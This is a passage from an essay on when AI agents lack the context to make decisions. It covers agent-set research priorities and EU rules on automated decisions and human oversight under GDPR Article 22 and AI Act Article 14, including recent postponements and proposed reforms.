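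An agent setting a laboratory's research priorities may lack facts that people there can supply, such as that the best theorist is about to leave, or that a similar project failed last year and nobody published the result. According to Africa, Anthropic named insufficient context as one of the remaining obstacles to automating its own work, and responded with shared documents and tools. But nobody at the laboratory knows which research direction will succeed, so the agent can't find that out by asking them. Priorities also involve questions of value, such as whether to worry more about AI that manipulates people or AI that helps to make weapons. The answers depend partly on the laboratory's purpose, which its leaders have to decide.

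Keeping agents away from the whole task would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would use what the staff know and leave questions of value to people with the authority to answer them, but it would do little about the difficulty of predicting which research will work, where human judgment is poor too. Under the delegation rule, L is so large for the release of a powerful system that the time people spend hardly matters, and the comparison comes down to p against e. If people also misjudge safety, putting a person in charge isn't enough, and the laboratory needs evidence that doesn't all depend on the same assumption. But an agent could reasonably choose next week's experiments now, because a bad choice would waste only a week.

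Researchers could measure how much context matters for these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a finished research project, including meeting notes and code, and comparing how well agents and people would have continued it. Running the agents with and without the meeting notes would give some idea of how much of their weakness comes from missing context.

### What EU law requires

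Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision. The right to give a point of view lets the person supply context that the system was missing.

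A rule against solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, even one who contributes nothing. *Supervising Automated Decisions* explains that using an algorithm's output doesn't in itself break the rule if the output is only part of the decision and a person ultimately makes it. A reviewer who approves everything by habit makes the process appear to meet that condition without changing any result.

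*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes four Uber drivers who challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. A driver may have an innocent explanation for an odd pattern of trips, but can't offer it without knowing what triggered the flag. Other drivers used their GDPR right of access to seek information about how Uber's systems affected their work, and in 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered the company to disclose some of it.

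The European Commission has proposed changes to these rights in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would give employers more grounds to refuse such requests for data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that the proposal could also make automated decisions the default in employment and credit, with human intervention as a formality. By March 2026, the member states appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22 in their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

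None of this is law yet. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

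The AI Act, by contrast, lists "high-risk" systems, including those for screening job applicants and scoring credit, and imposes duties on them without banning them. The list is based on how much harm a system could do, not on whether it lacks context. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

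Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The AI Act leaves data-protection law in place, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), so Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

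Neither article would stop an agent from choosing the metric for the support dashboard, because that is not a decision about a person and support dashboards aren't on the high-risk list. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will also require organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not specifically require the overseers to know anything about the case that the system doesn't. An employer could appoint a well-trained reviewer who sees only the data the system used to reject an applicant and has no way of learning that the applicant spent the two-year gap in their career caring for a parent.
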